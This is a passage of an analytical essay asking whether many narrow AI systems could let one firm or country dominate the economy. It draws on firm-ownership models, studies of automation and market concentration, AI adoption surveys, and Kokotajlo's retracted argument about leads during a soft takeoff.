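Hanson's argument relies on the history of firms run by people, but AI might change what limits a firm's size. One of those limits is local knowledge. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and the people who have it can't easily pass it on. A shopkeeper may know which customer always buys peppermint ice cream, while an executive in another city doesn't.

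Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens when AI can collect and use such knowledge at headquarters. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a small chain of cafés. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so headquarters can't pay a manager for each hour spent learning the neighbourhood's tastes. The parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to invest, and finally they produce and divide the proceeds. They divide them by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add to the groups that could form, and the managers can't form a group without headquarters.

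Ownership affects effort because a manager who owns the café could still earn something from it if talks with headquarters broke down. Two numbers determine which arrangement is better. The coordination multiplier λ is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. Leaving out a term that is the same under both arrangements, a manager's incentive to make an effort is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if the manager does. Central ownership therefore gives the managers stronger incentives if

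λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has stronger incentives under central ownership, so this condition is enough to make the chain as a whole more productive. If α is 0.2, for example, the condition is met if joint direction makes effort at least 60% more productive. Central ownership can still make the chain more productive below that level if headquarters' effort is especially valuable.

Suppose, as Hayek did, that only the local manager can hold the local knowledge, and that the café is worthless without it. In the model, headquarters then gains nothing by owning both cafés, and its ownership removes the managers' reason to make an effort, so local ownership is always better. AI can reverse this result by turning the knowledge into data that headquarters can store. Headquarters can then own the café and the knowledge together, and the condition above applies again.

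A second obstacle is that headquarters may not be able to process all the information it receives. If there are *N* managers and headquarters can coordinate only *K* of their cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With a hundred cafés and α still at 0.2, coordination must make effort more than 12 times as productive if headquarters can handle only ten cafés. The threshold falls to 2.4 if headquarters can handle fifty, and to 1.2 if it can handle all hundred. In this model, AI that only helps managers read and compare more reports can therefore change who should own a business.

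Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers, and they consider early evidence on market concentration largely consistent with this. Their prediction is about AI that can do all human cognitive work, but their historical examples involve much simpler systems. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and in 1991 it launched software that generated each store's orders. These examples suggest that narrow programs together can already shift control to the centre.

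The model is less informative about control of the whole economy. It assumes that any two assets coordinated together gain by the same factor λ, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption. A chain of cafés may gain a lot from common purchasing and pricing, but a bakery and a shipyard have little to coordinate. If λ is close to 1 for unrelated trades, the model gives no reason to put them under one owner. It also has only one headquarters, so it can't show whether one chain will beat another. Two competing chains with equally good AI might each absorb hundreds of independent cafés without either dominating even the café trade.

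Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that if AI makes the expertise of headquarters easy to transfer, local ownership may become practical where it wasn't before. An independent café with good purchasing software, for example, might no longer need to belong to a chain. They expect centralisation to prevail where the gains from coordination are large, but list other forces against it. AI may handle rare situations badly, some decisions may have to be made faster than a distant computer can reply, and the law may require a licensed person on site. They think these exceptions will probably shrink as AI improves, but that local decisions may do better when conditions change quickly.

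### One model under many applications

Drexler and Hanson wrote in early 2019, just before general-purpose models changed the economics of AI services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Drexler's report gave the impression that developers would train a separate system from scratch for each task. That made sense when training was cheap, but developers now train one large general-purpose model and adapt it to many tasks at little extra cost.

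The article illustrates the difference with invented figures. If automating any one task from scratch cost $1 trillion, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others gradually. If instead a general model cost $999 billion and adapting it to each task cost another $1 billion, automating a hundred tasks would cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. The first task would cost as much as before, but the others would follow quickly.

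On these figures, a general model also creates economies of scope. A company that already has the model can enter a new market for $1 billion, while a newcomer building its own must spend $1 trillion. If nobody sold access to such models, the company would have a thousandfold cost advantage in every market it entered. Because the same advantage would apply in each, one company could win a hundred markets that would otherwise be separate contests. But if another developer sells access at a reasonable price, the newcomer can enter for little more than the cost of adapting the model.

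The article describes this as one large lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson predicted. But it concedes that generality increases gradually, since each model in the GPT series was more general than the last, so the lump may arrive over several years. Even if the cost of building a model comes in one lump, its effects may not, because each firm still has to integrate the applications.

According to the article, AI services are likely to depend on a few developers because training a leading model is so expensive. Thousands of applications could have different names, owners and customers but run on the same three or four models. A fault in one model could then appear in thousands of products, and its developer could affect them all by raising prices or withdrawing the service.

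According to the article, a developer two orders of magnitude behind the leader will have practically no customers. That seems too strong for simple tasks because, as the article itself notes, general models cost more to run than specialised ones, so a firm will want the smallest model that does the job acceptably. An AI chief executive might need the most capable model available, but a translation service doesn't, and reading invoices is probably easier still. Owners of narrow systems have less need for the best model, so an actor that relies on many such systems is poorly protected against rivals with cheaper, less capable models. The leading developer's advantage should be greatest for difficult work that covers many fields, where the systems are no longer narrow.

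### Who owns, who supplies and who profits

Suppose a manufacturer owns three hundred applications that all run on a model it rents from a developer. The manufacturer decides what the applications do and holds the records they use. The developer controls the model, which every application needs, but it doesn't own the factory, the lorries or the contracts with customers. The profit might go to either company. It might also go to the manufacturer's customers, if competition forces it to lower its prices, or to the developer's chip supplier.

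The developer's share of the savings depends on the manufacturer's alternatives. Suppose an invoice reader saves the manufacturer $100,000 a year with the best model and $90,000 with a rival's. The developer can charge at most $10,000 a year more than the rival. If competition has pushed the rival's price down to its costs and both models cost the same to run, the developer can keep only a tenth of what its model saves. It can have a customer in every industry and still earn a small part of the value it creates. If there were no rival, it could charge almost the full $100,000.

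The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, counting only profits above a normal return on investment. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Nordhaus put the innovators' initial share at about 7% and judged that these extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year, halving in a little over three years.

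If a single developer's AI model raised world output by 10%, the gain would be about $12.6 trillion, based on the IMF's projection for 2026. A developer that kept 2.2% of that gain would earn about $280 billion a year. This would be an extraordinary profit for one company but only 0.2% of the enlarged world economy.

A larger gain wouldn't solve the problem. If a developer starts with almost nothing, keeps a fraction *c* of the gain, and world output grows to *G* times its old level, the developer's share of the total is

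c × (G − 1)/G.

This share can never exceed *c*, however large *G* becomes. If the developer kept 2.2% of the gain, Nordhaus's average, it would always have less than 2.2% of world output. If world output quadrupled, the developer would need to keep over two-thirds of the gain, about thirty times that average, to have more than half of the total. Bottleneck tasks would make this even harder.

AI developers might keep more than 2.2%. Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy in which most innovators had competitors. Training costs keep many potential competitors out of AI, and a developer can run its model on its own computers, so customers can use it for years without being able to examine how it works inside. It can also charge a bank more than a bakery. But a developer with even two or three close rivals may have to cut its prices quickly, and customers can move simple tasks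 to cheaper models. Nordhaus's data don't show which effect will be stronger, because they end long before anyone sold access to a general-purpose model. A developer would still have to keep a much larger share than most innovators do to become economically dominant only by renting out its model.

The developer could try to keep more of the gains by reserving the best version of its model for itself and competing with the manufacturers that would otherwise rent it. It would then face the make-or-buy problem again on a much larger scale, because it would need factories, licences, delivery networks and people who understand each trade. The manufacturers would also have a strong reason to switch to another developer. This strategy looks most promising where software does nearly all the work and customers can change supplier easily, and much harder in steelmaking or surgery.

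A country could become economically dominant without any one firm winning in every industry, because its output includes the wages, profits and investment income of all the firms within its borders. An American car maker and an American software company can add to the same national total without having an owner in common. National conditions such as cheap electricity, good universities and plentiful investment can also help many industries at once, so correlated success across industries is much easier to explain for a country than for a company.

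But a country has looser control, because its government can tax and regulate these firms without directing most of what they do, and their interests may conflict with its own. Developers want foreign customers, and competition between developers passes much of the benefit to those customers through lower prices. The government could ban developers from selling their best models abroad, which would slow the spread of the technology for a while. But the country would lose export income, and any foreign developer able to supply similar models would gain a market.

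## What the data show about automation and market concentration

Factories have used robots for decades and offices have used software for longer, so economists can check whether the firms that automated early came to dominate their industries. Their findings are relevant to the second step of the many-systems argument, control by a single actor. Most of the evidence is about the United States and France, and nearly all the studies of market share use data from before generative AI.

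### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure of market concentration is the share of an industry's sales that goes to its four or twenty largest firms. It ignores how those firms divide that share. If four firms each have 20% of a market, the top-four share is 80%. It would also be 80% if one firm had 65% and the next three had 5% each, although one firm would then dominate the market.

The Herfindahl index, often called the HHI, distinguishes these cases by squaring each firm's share before adding them up:

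HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index runs from almost 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 1 for a monopoly. It is 0.162 for the market with four equal leaders and 0.432 for the market with one dominant firm. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is about six for the first market and just over two for the second.

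A markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. A firm that sells a bracket for $12 when making one more costs $10 has a markup of 1.2. Economists use markups because concentration is a poor guide to market power. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) points out that higher concentration can accompany either more or less competition. For example, an efficient retailer that cuts its prices and drives weaker shops out of business makes its market more concentrated, but its customers pay less.

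Concentration can also rise nationally while falling locally. For example, ten towns of equal size might each have two equally large hardware shops, with all twenty shops under different owners. The index is 0.5 within each town and 0.05 for the ten towns together. Then a chain opens a branch in every town and takes a third of the sales, equally from both shops. The index within each town falls to 0.33, because customers now have three shops instead of two, but the index for the ten towns together rises to 0.13.

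Kwon and colleagues cite several studies on this pattern in the United States, where large firms have expanded into more places and product markets. Local concentration matters more to a shopper, but economic dominance depends on a chain's total share, even if it faces a competitor on every high street.

### A century of growing firms

The American tax authority has published tables of corporations by size since 1918. Kwon and colleagues digitised a century of these tables and used them to estimate how much the largest corporations held. In the early 1930s, the top 1% of corporations owned 70% of all corporate assets. By the end of the data, they owned 97%. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. The top 1%'s share of sales rose less, by 20 percentage points between 1959 and 2018, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

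The top 0.1% consists of thousands of corporations, so its 88% share doesn't mean that any one firm is close to complete control. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the very largest firms, such as the top twenty, tend to find weaker trends. Being large relative to other firms seems to have become more useful, but there is less evidence that this is true of being gigantic, as a single dominant firm would have to be.

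In manufacturing, the hundred largest firms raised their share of assets from about 20% in 1909 to over 50% in the 1970s, mostly before factories had industrial robots. Concentration in services, retail and wholesale rose more strongly after the 1970s. This sequence would fit machines first benefiting large factories and computers later benefiting large shops and offices, but cheaper transport and national advertising could have produced a similar one. Concentration was rising long before AI, so a recent increase isn't necessarily due to AI.

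Much of the modern debate began with *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, by David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen. They tried to explain why workers' share of national income had fallen, and suggested that globalisation or new technology had moved sales towards the most productive firms in each industry, which they called superstar firms. These firms pay out a smaller share of their value added in wages, so the overall labour share can fall even if no individual firm's share does.

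Autor and colleagues examined US Economic Census records of individual firms since 1982. Concentration rose, and the labour share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. The labour share fell mainly because sales moved to firms with lower labour shares, rather than because of changes within the typical firm. They found similar patterns in other countries.

The increases in concentration are fairly small. In American manufacturing, the four largest firms in an industry held on average about 40.5% of its sales in the late 1990s and about 43.5% in 2012, according to figures from Autor and colleagues reproduced in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang, 2025). The four largest firms' share of employment stayed roughly flat. This combination fits automation, but it also fits outsourcing.

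Economists disagree more about markups. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup of publicly traded American firms rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median firm's markup hardly changed, so the rise came from firms whose markups were already high and from sales moving towards them. These estimates fit the superstar account well and, if correct, would mean a large increase in market power.

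Marginal cost doesn't appear in company accounts, so economists must infer it. De Loecker and his co-authors estimated markups by multiplying the ratio of a firm's sales to its spending on variable inputs by an estimate of how strongly output responds to those inputs. Their main measure of variable spending was the cost of goods sold, which leaves out much of what firms spend on marketing and management. James Traina (2018) argued that this spending also varies with output and has become a larger part of total costs. When he included it, most of the rise in markups disappeared.

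Suppose a firm has sales of $100 million and spends $60 million on making its goods and $20 million on overheads. If it replaces some factory work with software and staff at headquarters, production costs might fall to $50 million and overheads rise to $30 million. The ratio of sales to production costs would rise from 1.67 to 2, although total costs and profits would stay the same. Automation could therefore raise measured markups without giving the firm any more power over its customers. The tax data that Kwon and colleagues used show no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales, only a slight increase since the 1980s. This fits Traina's figures better than it fits a large rise in market power.

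### Robots and the firms that buy them

For a direct test of whether automation helps a firm win sales, economists need to know which firms automated. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, combined surveys, customs records, tax files and robot suppliers' client lists to find out which French manufacturers bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of the 55,390 firms in the sample did, but those 598 accounted for about 20% of manufacturing employment and value added. Their breakdown by size, from Acemoglu and colleagues' *Online Appendix for “Competing with Robots”*, shows how unevenly the robots had spread:

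| Workers in 2010 | Firms | Share of firms that bought robots | Share of the group's working hours in firms that bought robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 | 21 | 57.1% | 78.0% |
| 250 to 5,000 | 1,114 | 15.2% | 21.3% |
| 10 to 250 | 19,975 | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 10 or fewer | 34,280 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Acemoglu and colleagues compared firms with and without robots, adjusting for initial size, value added per worker, industry, location and membership of a larger corporate group. Over the five years, value added grew about 20% more in firms that bought robots, and employment grew about 11% more. The differences fell to about 9% and 5% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Among exporters, firms with robots also lowered their prices, so their growth in value added probably reflects higher output rather than higher prices.

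Some of this growth seems to have come at other firms' expense. When robot buyers' share of the sales in a firm's markets rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's employment fell by about 2.5% and its value added by about 2.1%, though the value-added estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that with robot adoption at 20%, the average in their sample, robot buyers' own hiring added 0.7% to industry employment and losses at competitors took away 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%.

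This is good evidence that firms that automate grow faster than those that don't. But their share of value added rises only modestly, even if robots caused all of the extra growth. Suppose the robot buyers start with 20% of value added and grow 9% or 10% more than other firms over five years, as the employment-weighted estimate suggests. Their share would rise to about 21.5%, or to about 23.5% with the larger unweighted estimate. Those gains are also divided among 598 firms, many of which compete with one another.

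Firooz and colleagues studied the link between automation and concentration in 12 American manufacturing industries from 2007 to 2018. They compared robots per thousand workers with the sales share of the top 1% of publicly traded firms in each industry. A simple comparison could mislead, because large firms might buy robots after gaining market share for some other reason. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that predicts automation but should affect concentration only through automation. Their instrument was earlier robot use in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden.

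With this method, an increase of one standard deviation in robot density went with an increase of about 10 percentage points in the top 1%'s share of sales, which averaged about 30%. Robot density had no significant link to their share of employment. Ten points is a large effect, but one standard deviation in this sample is also a very large difference, at 2.36 on the study's logarithmic scale, or more than ten times as many robots per worker. The sample is small, with twelve industries, and European robot use is an imperfect instrument. For example, if a worldwide change in the car industry led European firms to buy robots and also helped the largest American car makers in some other way, the method would wrongly attribute the whole gain to robots.

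Firooz and colleagues base their explanation on fixed costs. If a robot system costs $1 million a year to install and maintain, regardless of output, and saves $5 per unit, it is profitable only for firms that make more than 200,000 units a year. If robots become cheaper and the saving rises to $10, a firm that makes 500,000 units gains another $2.5 million a year. But a firm that makes 150,000 units would now profit from automating too.

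Cheaper robots therefore have two opposite effects on concentration. They help the large firms that already use them, but they also let medium-sized firms start using robots and win back sales. In the researchers' model, fitted to American manufacturing, the first effect has been stronger so far. The 40% fall in the relative price of robots over about two decades explains about half of the rise in sales concentration. But if robots became cheap enough for most firms to use, a further fall in price could reduce concentration. Narrow AI systems such as invoice readers are often far cheaper to install than a line of robots, so they may reach that point much sooner.

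### Software and AI before chatbots

Firms can share the benefits of software more easily than those of robots, but often choose not to. In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, Bessen (2020) used instrumental variables to study proprietary information technology, the systems firms build or commission for their own use. Bessen found that it accounted for most of the growth in industry concentration and that the top four firms in each industry benefited disproportionately. American firms were spending about $250 billion a year on proprietary software.

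This result supports the argument that many narrow systems together could give one actor economic dominance, even if no single program is exceptional. A retailer's ordering software and a bank's fraud checks are ordinary tools, but together such systems seem to have helped the leading firms pull ahead of their rivals. The result applies only to proprietary software, so a manufacturer that subscribes to the same route planner as its rivals has no reason, on this evidence, to expect a larger market share.

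*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) looks specifically at AI. Few firms report how much they spend on AI, so the researchers counted employees with AI skills. They used job postings to identify the skills associated with machine learning, computer vision and language processing, then searched for those skills in a database of résumés covering 535 million people worldwide. Their main sample contains about a thousand publicly traded American firms outside the technology sector, from 2010 to 2018. Over that period, the share of jobs requiring AI skills grew more than sevenfold.

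Babina and colleagues found that firms which increased their share of AI workers by one standard deviation more than others had about 19.5% more growth in sales over eight years, 18.1% more in employment and 22.3% more in market value. The gains were much stronger at firms that were already large, which they suggest is because large firms have more data to train their systems on.

They also compared 275 industries. Where the share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more, the largest firm's market share rose by an extra 1.4 percentage points and the Herfindahl index by an extra 0.012. Both estimates control for initial differences between industries and are only weakly statistically significant. The rise in the Herfindahl index was larger in census data that include private firms. The researchers warn that the industry results don't necessarily show a causal effect, since industries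 that invested in AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The way these firms grew doesn't fit the argument well. The imaginary manufacturer wins through lower costs, but firms that invested in AI didn't become more productive. Their costs rose about as much as their sales, and their sales per worker hardly changed. AI helped them grow by introducing more products, as their additional trademarks and product patents show. There is little sign that it let large firms undercut their competitors before 2018, though Babina and colleagues allow that efficiency gains may come later.

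Growth through new products could still produce a dominant firm. If AI makes it cheaper to enter an unfamiliar trade, a large firm might expand into one trade after another. A count of products doesn't show whether firms were doing this, because it includes both a car maker's new models and its first insurance policy. Babina and colleagues cite earlier research using census data that found a typical publicly traded American firm does the large majority of its business in one industry.

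### Did automation come first?

Automated firms may be large because automation made them grow, or because they were already large and could afford to automate. The French data lend considerable support to the second explanation. By 2015, more than half of the manufacturers with over 5,000 workers had bought robots, and these firms were clearly not small five years earlier. Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that firms with better prospects may be more likely to buy robots. A firm with a full order book, for example, may buy robots because it expects to grow, in which case the orders explain both the purchase and the growth.

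Acemoglu and colleagues find that the labour share in French manufacturing fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, although it rose in the average firm. Most of the downward pressure came from firms that bought robots, whose labour shares fell while those of other firms rose. They attribute 2.81 points of that pressure to robot adoption by firms that were already large, and only 0.14 points to the expansion of firms that adopted robots.

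Babina and colleagues have better evidence that AI investment came before growth. Firms that later invested in AI weren't already growing faster than others, and the extra growth appeared two to three years after the investment. The researchers also used firms' recruiting ties to universities as an instrument. Firms that had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research could find AI specialists more easily once the field took off, and those firms grew more too. This doesn't prove that AI caused the growth, because a strong computer science department may supply other useful graduates, but the researchers still found the effect after controlling for each university's overall strength in computer science.

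Both explanations are probably true. Babina and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which large firms invest more in AI and then grow larger. Such a loop can level off. Suppose being 10% larger leads a firm to invest enough in AI to grow by another 3%, and each later round of growth is 30% as large as the one before. The firm ends up about 14% larger than it started. Growth continues without limit only if each round is at least as large as the previous one, and a link between AI investment and growth doesn't establish that.

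Other causes may have contributed to concentration. Economists have blamed weaker antitrust enforcement, low interest rates and an ageing population, among other things. Any explanation that applies only to recent decades is hard to reconcile with Kwon and colleagues' century of data. But the data are compatible with a general tendency for new production methods to favour firms large enough to pay for them, with robots and software as the latest examples.

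### Which firms use AI now

Current surveys can show whether AI is becoming concentrated in a few large firms, as robots did in France. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any function during the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a national rate of 19.8% at the beginning of May. The rate was 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% for those with four or fewer. It had risen since December among firms with at least 20 employees but hadn't changed significantly among smaller ones.

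Larger firms were still more likely than smaller ones to use AI in the autumn. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, used an AI model to chart the bureau's release of 22 October. The adoption rate, averaged over six surveys, was 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99 and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. Poleg, in *AI adoption by firm size*, puts the rate for the smallest firms at roughly one-fifth in August. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so figures from before then aren't comparable.

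Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, but the gap is much smaller than it was with robots. French manufacturers with 250 to 5,000 workers were eight times as likely to buy robots as those with 10 to 250. American firms with over 250 employees are less than twice as likely to use AI as those with 20 to 49. The gap per worker may be smaller still, because a firm with more employees is more likely to have at least one who introduces AI. If each worker independently had a 1% chance of doing so, 92% of firms with 250 workers would use AI, compared with 4% of firms with four.

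Other surveys suggest that small firms have little trouble obtaining AI. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the census figures with a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Larger firms also used AI more in the Atlanta survey, but the rates among the smaller size groups were closer together, especially for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. Use was higher at younger firms, which are usually small, and at more productive ones.

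In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses that had been through its training programme, 86% used AI in August 2026, up from 56% in 2024. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) also reports that only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations. These owners chose to join a business course, so they are probably keener on new tools than most, but the gap between using AI and reorganising a business around it is likely to be at least as large elsewhere.

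AI use varies about as much by industry as by firm size. In May, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. Because large firms employ so many people, the 18% of firms that used AI accounted for 32% of employment.

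The many-systems argument depends on firms using AI broadly, which the working paper measures by counting the business functions in which each firm uses it. Most firms don't use it broadly yet. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Firms that used it more broadly tended to perform better commercially, as we would expect if the argument were right. But successful firms also have more money to spend on AI, so the correlation doesn't show whether broader use improved their performance. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI did so only to help people with their tasks, and just 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of it.

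So far, AI's effects are too small to give anyone a commanding lead. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. If a firm gained ten times that much and its rivals gained nothing, its productivity advantage would be 14%. However, the survey doesn't measure market share, and the most intensive users may differ from the average.

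### From one industry to the world economy

Even strong concentration within industries doesn't imply that anyone controls much of the economy. In an economy with 500 industries of equal size, automation might raise the leading firm's share of each from 20% to 30%. This would be a large change by any of the usual measures, but if each industry has a different leader, the largest firm's share of the whole economy rises only from 0.04% to 0.06%. The largest firm would have 30% of the economy only if it led all 500 industries, and studies that measure concentration one industry at a time can't show whether the same firm leads them all.

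The tax data are better suited to this question because they treat each company as a whole instead of dividing it among industries. In these data, large firms' share of the American economy has risen but remains spread over thousands of owners. World markets are also less concentrated than American figures suggest. Census measures of manufacturing concentration, for instance, leave out imports, so the four largest domestic producers of a machine part may have 60% of American production while foreign firms supply much of what Americans buy.

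As Hadshar noted, no company earns even 1% of world output, which would be about $1.26 trillion on the IMF's projection for 2026. Walmart, then the world's largest company by sales, sold about $681 billion of goods and services in its financial year to January 2025. It spent about $512 billion of that on the things it sold, so its value added was at most $169 billion, or 0.13% of projected world output. It would take more than 370 companies of that size to produce half of world output.

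Countries start much closer to economic dominance than companies do. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about a quarter of world output and China about a sixth. Adjusted for lower prices in China, the Chinese share rises to about a fifth, which is larger than the American share on the same measure.

A country's superstar firms raise its share of the world economy only if their gains come from abroad or add to total output. When a French manufacturer with robots takes customers from a French manufacturer without them, France's share of the world economy doesn't change. Babina and colleagues found that American industries with more AI investment grew faster overall, with about 17% more sales for each standard deviation of investment, so not all of the growth was taken from domestic rivals. But concentration at home can increase for decades while a country's share of world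 output falls. According to World Bank figures, the United States produced about 40% of world output in 1960. Since then, its largest companies have become a much larger part of its economy, while its share of world output has fallen to about a quarter.

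## How long a lead lasts

Suppose a manufacturer has sales of $1 billion a year and costs of $950 million, and its AI systems cut those costs by 10%. If it keeps its prices the same, it earns an extra $95 million a year. If its rivals install equally good systems after six months, it gains about $48 million before competition forces prices down. If they take ten years, it gains $950 million, perhaps enough to buy one or two of those rivals.

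Measuring a lead in time makes it easier to compare across firms and countries. Suppose followers always reach the leader's present level of productivity *d* years later, and productivity everywhere grows by a factor of *G* each year. The leader is then *G*ᵈ times as productive as the followers. A seven-month lead would make the leader only 2% more productive if productivity grew by 3.5% a year, the highest forecast that Haskel and Corrado cite, and 50% more productive if it doubled every year. For a one-year lead to make the United States three times as productive as everyone else, productivity would have to triple every year.

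### The case for short leads

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued that AI progress could become fast enough for short leads to matter. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) starts from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People often cited Christiano's gradual picture, known as a soft takeoff, as a reason not to expect a single winner. Kokotajlo accepted the picture but still gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

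Kokotajlo's argument begins with military history. He borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, and claimed that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country was at least 400 points stronger than the whole world had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A great power 30 years ahead of its contemporaries could therefore have conquered them. If progress is 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be.

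Kokotajlo argued that one project could get that far ahead even when the rest of the world does most of the research, because it can use everyone else's published discoveries and keep its own secret. Suppose ten projects each make 100 discoveries a year, and nine of them publish everything while the tenth publishes nothing. After a year, the nine can each use 900 discoveries and the tenth can use 1,000, although it made only a tenth of them. If more discoveries also make research faster, the tenth project's lead in discoveries keeps growing.

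This works only if the secrets are kept. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to increase only slightly, even if research became 100 times faster, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. He also thought a project could survive for years without selling its inventions, as DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered.

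In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and one of them has a one-year lead, but spying, leaks and sales reduce it to six months. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster than usual, six months equals 5 to 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo gave 15 to 150 years, which implies a larger speed-up.

Two of Kokotajlo's replies to objections count against the many-systems route. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo's explanation was that entire economies are much leakier than AI projects. He also doubted that rivals could form a coalition to share AI research, arguing that AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face, while an economy depends on countless actions by millions of people. A firm or country with hundreds of ordinary systems,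 spread over factories, offices and shops, is much more like England's economy than a secret laboratory.

### The flaw

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had mistakenly treated a lead measured in secret ideas as a lead measured in time. When everyone's research speeds up, the same number of secret ideas gives a shorter lead in time.

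Suppose a leader has 90 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If the rival's research becomes ten times faster, it gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. The leader would need 900 such ideas to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were providing 90% of both cars' acceleration. The distance between them grows slightly, while the gap in time shrinks greatly.

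Faster progress also shortens the lead that a project needs, but the project still needs to be the same number of ideas ahead. At the old pace of 30 ideas a year, a 30-year lead was 900 ideas. At the new pace of 300 a year, a three-year lead is also 900 ideas, so a leader that is only 90 ideas ahead still has to find the other 810. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century, unless the leader did a large part of the world's research itself.

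Kokotajlo gave up the argument but kept parts of it. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during a soft takeoff, and that leads of that length were reasonably common. He thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead, and that a company might take control of a government through lobbying and activism instead of having to defeat it. He agreed with a reader that the original claim survived, but said the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". He still guessed that a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, because leaks would not speed up as much as AI research.

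Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually be able to win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. He doubted only that smaller actors, such as companies, could do the same.

The flaw is especially damaging to an actor that relies on many narrow systems. A manufacturer that rents its general-purpose model and buys most of its tools gets nearly all its improvements from outside, and its rivals get the same ones. Its own share of the progress may be well under the 10% in Kokotajlo's example.

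A reader of the review distinguished a "broad" decisive advantage, spread over many capabilities, from a "tall" one, which is an overwhelming lead in a single capability. The many-systems argument depends on a broad advantage. The reader expected progress in each capability to be fast at first and then slow as the easy discoveries ran out, so actors with different starting points would become good at different things. That would make it hard for one actor to lead in every capability.

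There is also a limit to how well anyone can do a narrow task. If the leader's invoice reader makes mistakes on 1% of invoices and a rival's on 2%, the leader can improve by at most one percentage point, while the rival can improve by two. Once both are nearly perfect, the lead is over, even if the rival never learned how the leader's system works.

### How rivals copy a narrow system

The easiest way to catch up is to buy the product. If a supplier sells its route planner to everyone, a late adopter can have the current version within weeks without needing to know how it works.

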